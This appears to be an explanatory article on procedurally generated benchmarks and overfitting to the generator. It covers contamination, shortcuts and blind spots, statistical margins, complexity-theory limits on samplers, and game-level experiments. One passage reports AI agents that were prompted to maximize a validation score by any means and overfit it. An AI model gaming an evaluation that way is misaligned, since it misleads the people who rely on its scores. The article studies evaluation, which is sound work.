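# Procedurally generated tests and overfitting to the generator

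## Fresh test items and the generators that make them

A procedurally generated test evaluates an AI system on new items (questions, puzzles, game levels or scenarios) each time someone runs it. A generator, which can be a template, a computer program or a language model, produces the items and usually their correct answers. Researchers use such tests on language models, for tasks such as arithmetic and logic puzzles, and on agents that play video games. Because the generator stays the same from run to run, a system that developers optimize on the test can fit the generator's patterns and gaps instead of acquiring the skill the testers care about.

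The older approach is a fixed test set, the same list of items used for years. Its best-known problem is contamination, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Developers train language models on text from the web, where test items also appear, often with their solutions, so a model can repeat a memorized answer instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 programming problems from public code repositories. Every frontier model the company probed could reproduce the reference fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some of the problems, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Filtering the training data has limited effect because most filters look for matching strings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*,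 Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the examples they found. The researchers also found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

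Keeping the test set secret stops its items from leaking, but developers can still overfit to it by trying many versions of a system, keeping the one that scores best and building on it. If twenty versions each have a true accuracy of 50% and make unrelated mistakes, the best score on a 100-item test will typically be around 59%, because luck moves each score by about 5 points either way. The extra 9 points vanish on new items. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, explain that once feedback from the test shapes the choice of model, the model and the test set are no longer independent, so the usual guarantees that a sample average lies close to the true average no longer apply directly. ARC Prize, which runs a competition on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, identified this risk in its own private test set, which held only 100 tasks, had not changed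 since 2019 and had been used to score roughly 10,000 submissions.

In practice, reusing a test usually does only modest damage. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately chose training settings by their test scores, which textbooks forbid. Scores rose, but in 20 of 24 pairings of model architecture and benchmark the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. One explanation they cite is that models for the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, so testing twenty versions amounts to far fewer than twenty independent tries. Developers' habit of reacting only to clear new records also offers protection, but Allouah and Duchi warn that this protection can weaken when a leaderboard reports many criteria, since many more submissions can then be best at something. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't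 Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found little overfitting when AI agents did machine learning research in the normal way. When the agents had access to the validation data (the data for comparing candidate models) and a prompt to maximize the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Overfitting through reuse is therefore a weaker reason to generate tests than contamination, except where a person or program tries very hard to raise the score.

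A generator addresses both problems by replacing the items. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well language model benchmarks measure what they claim to, lists procedurally generated tasks as a way to keep benchmarks up to date. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present a library of over 100 generators and make the stronger claim that generation eliminates worries about memorization, because no two items are identical.

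### How a generator makes an item

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple word problem to explain its method of turning existing problems into generators. A person has n apples and gives away k, where 0 < k < n < 100, and the question is how many remain.

1. The tester supplies a seed, the number that fixes the generator's random choices, so that the same seed always gives the same item. From the seed the program draws the two numbers, say n = 23 and k = 41.
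2. The program checks the draw against the condition. Nobody can give away 41 apples out of 23, so it discards the pair, draws again and gets n = 62 and k = 17.
3. It fills in the text: Maya has 62 apples and gives away 17. How many apples does Maya have left?
4. It computes the answer from the numbers, without going through the text: 62 − 17 = 45.
5. Once the system under test has responded, a grader compares the final number in the response with 45.

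The condition also determines how many items are possible. For each n from 2 to 99, k can take n − 1 values, so the number of distinct pairs is 1 + 2 + … + 98 = (98 × 99)/2 = 4,851. Using a list of twenty names in place of Maya raises the number of different texts to 97,020. If all pairs are equally likely, a test of 83 items has a slightly better than even chance of repeating a number pair. A generator needs far more possible items than this one before we can safely assume that no two items will coincide.

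By using the same seeds, two laboratories can run the same items, then discard them and generate new ones. Some researchers also freeze a batch. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), a test of reasoning in which new evidence can overturn an earlier conclusion, has 1,440 fixed items for comparing models and a generator that can produce more. A frozen batch can leak like any other fixed test set.

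### Templates, programs and language models

The apples example is a template. Only the contents of its slots vary (numbers, names, perhaps a choice of phrasing), while the solution steps stay the same. The template's author writes one formula that gives the answer to every item. This takes little work, but Cheng and colleagues point out that if the program that computes the answers leaves out a condition in the text or solves for the wrong quantity, the error spreads unnoticed to many items. Slots can also receive values that make no sense in the story, such as 62 for the number of Maya's grandmothers.

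A program also builds the structure of the item, such as the graph, the maze or the set of clues. It has more generator parameters, the settings that control what a generator can produce. Stojanovski and colleagues sort theirs into difficulty (the number of nodes in a graph, the length of a word), structure (the depth of a proof, the types of constraint) and style (variable names, number formats). With so many settings varying, one short formula seldom covers every item, so they use a solver to get the answers. In ArgGYM, an item is a function of the task, the settings and the seed. The program constructs a candidate set of facts and rules, checks that it involves the kind of reasoning the task requires, and passes it to an engine that works out which claims stand. The program discards candidates that fail. Where a task has many right answers, the engine applies the submitted answer and accepts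 it if the required result follows.

The answers are then only as reliable as the solver, so Deveci and colleagues recomputed theirs with a separately written engine. It reproduced the stored results in all 11,400 cases they checked, though the two engines differed in one convention about rules with identical content. An item with a correct label can still be unfair. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) generate images for computer vision and require every item to be solvable from the image alone. Their program limits how much of a chair other furniture can hide, because a viewer who sees only the legs cannot tell what the object is.

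A language model can write an entire item from an instruction, so anything may vary, including the topic and the form of the problem. This process doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so a human reviewer, a second model or some other separate check has to verify it. Items can have a wrong answer or two defensible ones. They can also be close copies of text that the writing model trained on, which is why *Measuring what Matters* recommends contamination checks whenever a language model produces the examples. The source of items may also change over time, as in *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for safety, security and privacy tests that keeps writing new items in response to how models have scored so far. VeRA uses a mixed method in which a language model writes the template and the answer program once, and ordinary code produces every item after that.

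### Blind spots and shortcuts

Two generators can produce the same set of items and still be different tests, because they can differ in how likely they are to produce each item. These probabilities make up the generator distribution, and a small coding choice can change them. Suppose the apples program draws n and k independently from 1 to 99 and discards the pairs that break the condition. All 4,851 remaining pairs are then equally likely. If the program instead draws n from 2 to 99 and then k from 1 to n − 1, the pair n = 2, k = 1 comes up once in 98 draws on average, while any given pair with n = 99 comes up once in 9,604.

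Testers use problems like the one about Maya's apples to predict performance on a wider range of cases, such as the arithmetic word problems in a school book. That range of cases, with their frequencies, is the target distribution. Occasionally the target is a definite collection. *ARC-GEN* (2025), for example, is a generator for the 400 training tasks of the original ARC-AGI puzzles, designed to match the statistical character of the handmade examples. More often the target is a loose idea of what the world contains. Fixed datasets have the same difficulty in a less visible form. Nugent and Deng observe that one can treat a fixed dataset as draws from a generator under an unknown selection process.

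A blind spot is a kind of case in the target distribution that the generator never or rarely produces. The apples generator has many. Maya never receives apples, and she never gives all of them away, so the answer is never zero. No number reaches 100 or is a fraction, the text contains no irrelevant numbers, and every question has an answer. Some blind spots are a side effect of the validity check. The rule that keeps Nugent and Deng's chairs recognizable also removes chairs that are mostly hidden, as some are in any crowded room. Nugent and Deng also left out two upside-down body poses, which presumably matters little for most purposes but means the test doesn't cover some of a gymnast's poses.

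Blind spots allow shortcuts, which are rules that answer the generator's items correctly without using the skill under test. Every apples item is a subtraction with a positive answer, so a system that ignores the verb and always subtracts the smaller number from the larger scores 100%. If Maya has 5 apples and gets 2 more, the same system answers 3. Drawing more items from the generator cannot reveal this flaw, because the shortcut gives the correct answer for all 4,851 pairs. A richer template may only replace one shortcut with another. In the harder version that Cheng and colleagues give, the person buys m more apples after the gift. Plain subtraction fails on these items, but taking the first number, subtracting the second and adding the third always works.

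### Sample overfitting and generator overfitting

Suppose someone publishes 500 apples items and a system stores the answers. It scores 100% on those 500 and poorly on the next 500 from the same generator. This is called sample overfitting, which means doing well on particular items from earlier training or tuning and worse on new items from the same generator. Contamination and test-set reuse both lead to it, and testing on fresh items reveals it.

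The system that subtracts the smaller number from the larger has a different fault, generator overfitting. It does well on all items from one generator, including new ones, but worse on other cases of the same task, so fresh items from that generator don't help find the fault. The tester needs cases from elsewhere, ideally from a second generator, an independently built source of items for the same task that the developers kept out of training and tuning. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning about this problem in video games in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, writing that training on generated levels can lead to "overfitting on a higher level, to the distribution of generated levels".

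Related ideas appear in work on tests that are not generated. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for cases where training on copies of some benchmark items raises scores on the benchmark's other items but not on related benchmarks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that even a test with secret, human-made items can be overfitted if the public training items resemble the private ones too closely and a model has trained on enough public material. They believe this is happening on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, though they cannot tell how much it adds to the scores. With a generator, the resemblance is as close as it can be, because training and test items can come from the same distribution.

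Generators also make that kind of training easy. Stojanovski and colleagues, like Deveci and colleagues, offer their generators for training as well as testing, with the grader's result as the reward. If a generator can produce enough different items, a developer can train on a million of them without including any from the test, and a search for copied items will find nothing.

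## Theory: what fresh sampling guarantees and what it cannot

A developer can accurately estimate a system's average performance on the generator distribution from a thousand new items, even after training the system on a million others from the same generator. This holds however the system works, including when it has learned only patterns specific to the generator and not the skill under test.

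### The guarantee

Suppose a developer finishes a system, and only then does the tester draw n items independently from the generator. The grader marks each response right or wrong. Let p be the system's true error, the probability that it gets a random item from the generator distribution wrong. Let m be its measured error, the share of the n items that it got wrong. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that the two differ by more than a margin e:

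P(|m − p| > e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

Here exp(x) means the number 2.718… raised to the power x. The proof is short.

1. Give each item the value 1 if the system gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, then subtract p. Call the results Y₁ to Yₙ. Each has an average of zero, and m − p reaches e exactly when their sum reaches ne.
2. Pick any positive number t. The sum reaches ne exactly when exp(t × sum) reaches exp(tne). A positive quantity reaches a value a with probability at most its average divided by a, so the probability here is at most the average of exp(t × sum) divided by exp(tne).
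3. Because the items are independent, the average of exp(t × sum) is the product of the n separate averages of exp(tYᵢ). Each of these is at most exp(t²/8), a known limit for any quantity that has an average of zero and stays within a range of length 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nt²/8 − tne).
4. That expression is smallest at t = 4e, where it equals exp(−2ne²). The same argument covers a measured error that is too low, and adding the two cases gives the factor of 2.

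Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for e gives e = √(ln 40 / (2n)). For n = 1,000 the margin is 0.043, so with at least 95% confidence the measured error lies within 4.3 percentage points of the true one. This margin is cautious because it has to hold for every possible value of p. For a system whose true error is 10%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 1.9 points. Guaranteeing a margin of 1 point takes about 18,400 items, which a program can easily generate but would be impractical for people to write.

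The margin does not depend on the system's history. It is still 4.3 points if the developer tuned the system on a thousand earlier draws from the same generator, or trained it only on such draws. The system must only be finished before the test items are drawn. A fixed test set meets this condition only until the developer changes the system in response to a score.

Generators can break the other condition, independence between items. If a program writes 100 short stories and asks ten questions about each, a system that misreads one story may get all ten of its questions wrong. The tester should then count stories, with n = 100 and a margin of 13.6 points, even though the test has 1,000 questions. Predictable seeds do more damage, because if the tester always uses seeds 1 to 1,000, a developer can generate those items in advance, and the test is a fixed list again. The guarantee also concerns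 only agreement with the generator's answers. If the answer program is wrong on 3% of items, a flawless system has a true error of 3% on this test, and adding items only makes the estimate of that 3% more precise.

Fresh items may also be ones the system has seen before. The apples generator from the previous section, for example, has 4,851 equally likely number pairs. A system that has stored the answers to 500 pairs and fails on all the others has a true accuracy of 10.3%, and a fresh test will show roughly that. A system that has stored the answers to all 4,851 will score 100% on a fresh test, which is its true accuracy on the generator's distribution.

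### Picking the best of many candidates

The 4.3-point margin applies to one system that the tester names in advance. When a developer keeps the best of many candidates, luck raises the winning score, as in the earlier example with twenty versions. Fresh items don't remove this effect, but they make it small and easy to correct.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates. For each one, the probability that its measured error differs from its true error by more than e is at most 2 exp(−2ne²), so the probability that this happens for at least one candidate is at most 1,000 times that. Keeping the total at 5% requires e = √(ln(40,000) / (2n)), which is 7.3 points for n = 1,000. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Doubling the single-candidate margin, from 4.3 to 8.6 points, would take 64,000 candidates.

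| Items in the test | Margin for one system | Margin for the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 23.0 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 7.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |

The typical effect is smaller than these limits. If all 1,000 candidates have a true accuracy of 50% and each takes its own test of 1,000 items, chance moves each score by about 1.6 points either way, and the best score will typically be around 55%. The tester can remove the extra 5 points by testing the winner alone on another 1,000 freshly drawn items. Because the winner is now a single system fixed before the draw, its average score on the new items is 50% and the margin is again 4.3 points. A generator can produce the new items from a new seed, whereas retesting with a fixed test set uses up items that the tester cannot easily replace.

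New draws also help a developer who works in rounds, testing one version, studying the result and building the next. If every round has its own draw, each version is complete before its items exist, and the 7.3-point margin covers all 1,000 scores at once. Reusing the same 1,000 items in every round breaks the calculation, because the second version depends on the items through the first score. A corrected calculation would have to count every version the developer might have built. The first round has 1,001 possible scores, so there could be up to 1,001 second versions and about a million third ones. After a few dozen rounds, this worst-case count makes the margin too wide to be useful.

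### The difference between generator and target

So far, everything concerns performance on the generator's items. The tester wants to predict performance on the target distribution, and a simple identity shows what is missing. Write error(G) for the system's true error on the generator distribution and error(T) for its true error on the target distribution. Then

error(T) = measured error + [error(G) − measured error] + [error(T) − error(G)]

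The first bracket is sampling noise. Hoeffding's inequality bounds it, and it shrinks with more items. The second bracket doesn't depend on n, so even infinitely many items wouldn't change it.

The total variation distance between the generator and target distributions limits this second bracket. It is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of items differs between the two distributions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no items in common. If the right answers are the same under both distributions, the items that a system gets wrong form one such set, and the system's error on each distribution is the probability of that set under it. The two errors therefore cannot differ by more than the total variation distance.

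Two generators that can produce exactly the same items can still be far apart by this measure. The two versions of the apples program differ most on the set of pairs in which Maya starts with 51 or more apples. These pairs make up 74.7% of the items if the program draws both numbers independently and 50% if it draws the starting number first, so the distance between the versions is 24.7 percentage points. A system that fails on exactly those pairs would have a true error rate of 74.7% on the first version's test and 50% on the second's.

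This is the worst case. A system that fails equally often on every kind of item has the same error rate on every distribution, however far apart the distributions are. But training on the generator pushes the system toward the worst case, because it removes errors on the kinds of items the generator produces and does not directly remove errors on others.

For most targets, nobody can compute the distance, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible item, such as every arithmetic problem that a school book might contain. A lower limit is easier to get. If a system's error rate is 10 percentage points higher on a large sample from the target than on a large sample from the generator, the two distributions must be at least about 10 points apart. But this comparison requires some items from the target, which a tester with only a generator doesn't have.

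### A choice between two systems

This gap can reverse the ranking when a tester uses the generator to choose between systems. Suppose the generator misses a kind of item that makes up 20% of the target and represents the other 80% faithfully, so the total variation distance is 20 percentage points. Candidate A is equally accurate on all items. Candidate B has learned to handle the generator's items very well but handles the missing kind badly.

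| | Generated items (80% of the target) | Missing kind (20% of the target) | Whole target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Candidate B | 99% | 30% | 85.2% |

The last figure is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 30%. B is the worse system by 4.8 points, but its expected test score is 9 points higher than A's at any sample size. Larger samples therefore make the wrong choice more likely. If each candidate gets its own 10 items, B comes out ahead about 61% of the time, the two tie about 35% of the time, and A wins the rest. With 100 items each, B wins more than 99% of the time, and with 10,000 the tester is almost certain to choose it. Retesting the winner works well against luck, but here it will confirm that B scores 99%.

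With these accuracies, B is the better choice as long as the missing kind makes up less than 13% of the target. At a 20% share, B is still better if it gets at least 54% of the missing items right. A blind spot can therefore be harmless when the missing kind is rare, or when systems that do well on the generated items also do reasonably well on the missing ones. We cannot determine from theory how often real systems resemble B.

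The same arithmetic applies to each small change during development. A change that gains 1 point on the generated items and loses 5 on the missing kind makes the system worse on the target, since 0.8 × 1 is less than 0.2 × 5. A developer who keeps every change that raises the score will keep this one, even without intending to exploit the generator. A long series of such decisions can turn a system like A into a system like B while the score rises on every fresh test.

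A generator that very rarely produces the missing kind of item is almost as bad as one that never does. If the kind makes up one in 10,000 generated items, a test of 1,000 items contains none of it about 90% of the time. A tester who knows the kind's share of both the generated items and the target population can correct for the imbalance by giving each such item 2,000 times its normal weight, but would need about ten million draws to get 1,000 of them. Changing the generator's parameters takes much less work. Both fixes require the tester to know what the generator leaves out, which is one reason to use a second generator.

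### Why fast generators for hard problems leave gaps

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved that no fast generator can cover everything for one large family of yes-or-no problems, given a standard assumption of complexity theory. Under that assumption, even a careful author cannot remove every blind spot from a fast generator for these problems.

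An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Complexity theorists call such algorithms fast, and the class P contains the problems they can solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives an example of a harder kind of problem, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method that is much faster than trying all groups of 300. But a program can check a proposed list of 300 names in an instant, because the list contains only 44,850 pairs.

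That list is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that the answer is yes. NP is the class of problems where every yes answer has a certificate that a fast program can check. coNP is the class where every no answer has one. When the size of the group is part of the question, nobody knows a short certificate for a no answer to the friends problem, since it would have to rule out every possible group. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, which makes it at least as hard as all of them. The friends problem is in NP and is also NP-hard.

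Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are, no NP-hard problem can be in both. Every problem in NP can be translated into any NP-hard problem, so if an NP-hard problem had short certificates for its no answers, every problem in NP would have them too, and NP would equal coNP.

A sampler, in the paper's terms, is a program that uses a string of random bits to generate questions together with their correct yes or no answers. Yehuda and colleagues observe that those bits certify the answer. If the sampler, run on the bits u, produces the question x with the answer yes, anyone who has u can run it again, get the same output, and know that the answer is yes. If it produces x with the answer no, u certifies no in the same way. The check is fast because the sampler is fast, and u is short because a fast program cannot read many bits.

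So every question the sampler can produce has a short certificate for its answer, whether yes or no. The task restricted to those questions is in both NP and coNP, although the original task was NP-hard. The system under test never sees u, but the definitions of NP and coNP only require that a certificate exists.

The sampler must therefore miss some questions. If it could produce every question of an NP-hard problem, every question would have a certificate, and NP would equal coNP. It misses infinitely many, because an author could cover any finite number by storing them in the program with their answers.

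A version of the friends problem shows how such a gap arises. To make a question with the answer yes, a program can draw a random network, pick 300 people and make them all friends with one another. Making a question with the answer no is harder, because a random network may contain such a group by chance. One quick method is to divide everyone into 299 teams and allow friendships only between members of different teams. Any 300 people must then include two from the same team, who aren't friends, so the answer is no. But this method never produces a network that has no group of 300 mutual friends and also can't be divided into 299 such teams.

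The smallest case fits on a napkin. Ask for three mutual friends and use two teams. Five people in a ring, each friends only with their two neighbours, include no three mutual friends, and no division into two teams works because five is odd. The generator has a blind spot at the five-person ring. An author who notices can add rings, and then other networks with the same property will be missing. (For groups of three, a simple search gives the answer quickly, so a better generator would have no trouble. The theorem applies when the size of the group can grow with the network.)

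Yehuda and colleagues extend the argument in their conference slides to data augmentation, which starts from a small set of questions with known answers and applies changes that preserve the answer, such as renaming the people in a network. The certificate records which starting question the program chose and which changes it made. The argument still applies if someone spent months finding the exact answers to the starting questions, because those answers are a fixed part of a program that then runs fast.

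### How much easier the generated problems are

A problem in both NP and coNP is "easier" only in a technical sense and can still be very hard. For example, a generator can multiply two large primes and output the question of whether the product has a prime factor below a given number. It can compute the answer immediately from the primes, which also prove the answer, whether yes or no. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, and much of cryptography relies on that. Fast generators can therefore produce questions that are hard in practice, since the theorem rules out only full coverage of an NP-hard problem.

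It also doesn't give the size of the gap. Infinitely many missing questions may be a negligible share of the target or most of it. How much they harm the test depends on that share, as with the 20% in the example of A and B. For example, a logistics company may never meet the networks that its generator cannot produce.

In a third result, Yehuda and colleagues construct an NP-hard problem for which any fast sampler produces trivial questions, because with high probability the first bit of the question is the answer. A system that reads only that bit would score close to 100% on every fresh draw, with a tiny margin of error, without having learned anything about the original problem. This is an extreme form of the subtraction shortcut in the apples test, except that here no author, however clever, could write a fast generator that avoids it.

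The proof uses an artificial problem built to have this property, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often. Evidence that superficial features matter for more natural tasks has to come from experiments, such as those with SimpleLogic's generated logic questions.

### The unproved assumption and the ways around the theorem

The step that certifies answers by random bits needs no assumption, but the conclusion that the generated task is easier requires NP and coNP to differ, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, because if they were equal, a fast algorithm for any problem in NP would also settle its no answers, making NP and coNP the same. Computational Complexity described P versus NP as still open on December 3, 2026. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but doesn't expect to live to see a proof.

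The recent refutation of a neighbouring assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, may cause confusion. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-term clauses. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation by an internal Claude model. Both refutations give algorithms whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

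This does not affect the theorem, because Yehuda and colleagues make an assumption about which answers have short certificates, whereas the hypothesis was about the time it takes to find an answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would have made NP and coNP equal and the assumption false, but the new running times are far from polynomial. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), another post on Computational Complexity, OpenAI's exponent is of the order of n log log n / √(log n), whereas polynomial time would require an exponent of the order of log n. The post adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT increases the number of variables too much.

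The refutation doesn't make exact answers faster to compute either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameter choices that the algorithm does nothing cleverer than trying all possibilities until a formula reaches 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any formula that fits into a computer.

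Test authors can avoid the theorem's limits in more ordinary ways. Many generated tests pose problems, such as subtraction, that a fast algorithm solves completely. For these, a program can draw any item and then compute the answer, so any blind spots come from the author's choices, not from complexity theory.

Where the problem is NP-hard, the author can keep the items small and use a slow exact solver. The theorem describes how running time grows with size, so it doesn't apply to items of limited size. In a network of 30 people, a program that checks a billion groups a second can try every possible group in about a second. With 60 people, the same search takes over 36 years. Real solvers do far better than this on many inputs, and Computational Complexity notes that solvers might work well on the problems people care about even if P and NP differ. But limiting the test to small items creates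 another blind spot, this time for large ones. Yehuda and colleagues describe the choice as a catch-22 for training data, where one can have either a small amount from the right problem or a large amount from an easier one.

A tester can also generate questions without their answers. A program that doesn't need to know whether each answer is yes or no can easily produce every possible network. If the system under test replies with 300 names, the grader can check them. If it replies that no such group exists, the grader has no quick way to verify the claim and so can't mark it reliably.

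### An experiment with database queries

Yehuda and colleagues trained a neural network on conjunctive query containment to see the effect in a practical case. A conjunctive query asks a database for everything that meets a list of conditions, such as all people who follow someone who follows them back. The task is to decide whether the results of one query are among the results of another, whatever the database contains. For example, people who follow someone who follows them back are always among the people who follow someone, so the first query is contained in the second. Database software can use such facts to avoid repeating work. The problem is NP-complete.

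The researchers built their training data in a common way. They first sampled pairs of queries near the phase transition, the range of settings where random pairs switch from mostly one answer to mostly the other and where hard cases tend to concentrate. They labelled these pairs with Vampire, an automated theorem prover. Because exact labelling is slow, they then used data augmentation to create more pairs, changing the labelled ones in ways that keep the answer the same.

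On 500,000 new items from this training generator, the network scored 94.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. By the usual standards of machine learning, it had learned the task. If the items were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 0.2 points for a test of this size. Items that descend from the same original pair aren't fully independent, so the real margin is somewhat wider, but sampling noise cannot explain the results that followed.

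Yehuda and colleagues next tested the network on all 537,477,120 pairs of small queries, so the test involved no sampling. They report an accuracy of 80.4%, a drop of 13.8 points. Most small pairs have the answer no, so a program that always answers no would score over 90% on the same test, higher than the trained network.

The comparison with the constant answer partly understates the network's ability. A system trained on a mixture with many yes answers will answer yes too often where yes is rare, but may still tell the two apart fairly well. However, a change in the mixture is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If half of the training generator's items had the answer yes, an overall score of 94.2% means the network scored at least 88.4% on the yes items and the no items separately. Changing only the proportions could not bring the score below 88.4%, so a score of 80.4% would mean that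 the small pairs differed from the generated ones in kind as well as in proportion.

Another test set contained 250,000 harder pairs, balanced between yes and no so that a constant answer scores 50%. The network scored 64.7% on these, 29.5 points below its score on the training generator. But harder items would lower the score of most systems, including ones that had learned the general skill. The drop on the small pairs is better evidence of generator overfitting because greater size cannot explain it.

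Because total variation distance limits how much accuracy can change between two distributions, an accuracy drop also gives a minimum distance between them. The drop of 13.8 points means that the training generator's distribution was at least about 13.8 points from the uniform distribution over small pairs. For the harder set, the distance was at least about 29 points. The researchers could measure these drops only because they had labelled items from outside the generator.

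The experiment covers one task and one type of network, and it doesn't test the theorem, which would hold whatever the network scored. For the small pairs, complexity theory didn't make a gap unavoidable, because the researchers had exact answers for all 537 million and could have drawn a training set evenly from them. The drop on those pairs came from how the researchers produced the training items, a common method that many developers would have had no reason to doubt after seeing 94.2%.

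## Training experiments with generated game levels

A reinforcement learning agent learns a game by playing it. A neural network chooses each action from the screen image, and a training algorithm makes actions that led to reward more likely. At the start of each attempt, or episode, a program draws a seed from the set allowed for training and generates a level from it. Testers can hold back other seeds, so they can later test the agent on levels it has never seen.

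The first controlled evidence on overfitting to generators came from experiments with game levels, in which an experimenter can change one generator parameter, retrain the agent and compare its play. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and work from 2025 and 2026 has repeated some of them and revised others.

### How many levels it takes to stop memorizing

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) introduced the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles, which kill it on contact, to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin brings a reward. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, which came to about two million different levels. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps. The table gives the results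 for the larger of two network designs.

| Training levels | Solved, training levels | Solved, new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent trained on 100 levels plays them almost perfectly but fails on a third of new ones, which is sample overfitting. The number of levels needed to prevent it depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the cells around it, the gap between performance on training levels and new ones was still more than 5 points with 32,000 training levels and vanished only at 128,000. Standard image-recognition remedies, such as masking random patches of the screen during training, narrowed the CoinRun gap for agents trained on 500 levels.

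Procgen extended the test to 16 games, including CoinRun. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to the small sets in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough, although a larger set is harder to memorize. The researchers attribute this to a kind of curriculum, since a large set contains easy levels as well as hard ones.

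The researchers also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see what it contributed. Agents played levels in a fixed order, starting each episode at the first level, moving on after a success and stopping at a failure. They rarely got past the twentieth level, but in most games they became competent at the first several, and their training scores rose steadily. When the researchers shuffled the order at test time, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Atari games, long the standard benchmark in the field, present their levels in roughly this way.

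A small gap between scores on training levels and new levels can also be misleading. In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues noted that some gaps were small only because the agent played badly on both sets. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) proposes comparing every score with that of random button-pressing on the same levels. In CoinRun's easy mode, random play earns 3.28 out of 10, so it finds about a third of the coins, and an agent that solves two thirds of new levels is less skilled than it appears. In Heist, a game about collecting keys to open locks, longer training on 200 levels raised the score on those levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play. The score on new levels did not change and was no better than random play, so all of that agent's progress was sample overfitting.

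Keshari also found that a network's score can depend on how the tester picks its actions. The network outputs a probability for each of 15 actions, and the tester can either draw an action from these probabilities or always take the most likely one. In the game Miner, the same trained networks averaged 5.93 on new levels with the first method and 0.60 with the second, while random play scored 1.17. Of the eleven published codebases in Keshari's audit that test on new levels, nine use the first method without explicitly setting it in the test code. The agents in this study had little training, only 8 million steps in most games. The two methods should differ less for a well-trained network, which usually puts most of its probability on one action. Still, comparing the sizes of gaps across papers is risky without checking which method each paper used.

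### Generated levels and levels made by people

In all these tests, the training levels and the new levels came from one generator, so the tests could detect sample overfitting but not generator overfitting. Justesen and colleagues added human-designed levels as a second source. They wrote generators for four games based on commercial games from the 1980s (Frogs, Zelda, Boulderdash and Solarfox), using a research framework that already had five human-designed levels for each. The agents played a new generated level in every episode. Difficulty could be set from 0 to 1, and at the hardest setting a generator could produce around 10²⁴ different levels, far too many to memorize.

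Some agents trained at the hardest setting throughout. Others started at difficulty 0, and the difficulty rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen, agents that started at the hardest setting never learned to win. Agents trained with changing difficulty won 57% of the hardest generated levels but never won on the five human-designed levels.

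The other three games award points on different scales, so the table below shows the scores for the better training method in each game as percentages, where 0% is random play and 100% is the highest possible score.

| Game | Hardest generated levels | Human-designed levels, average |
|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |
| Zelda | 65% | 28% |
| Boulderdash | 18% | 10% |
| Solarfox | 66% | 66% |

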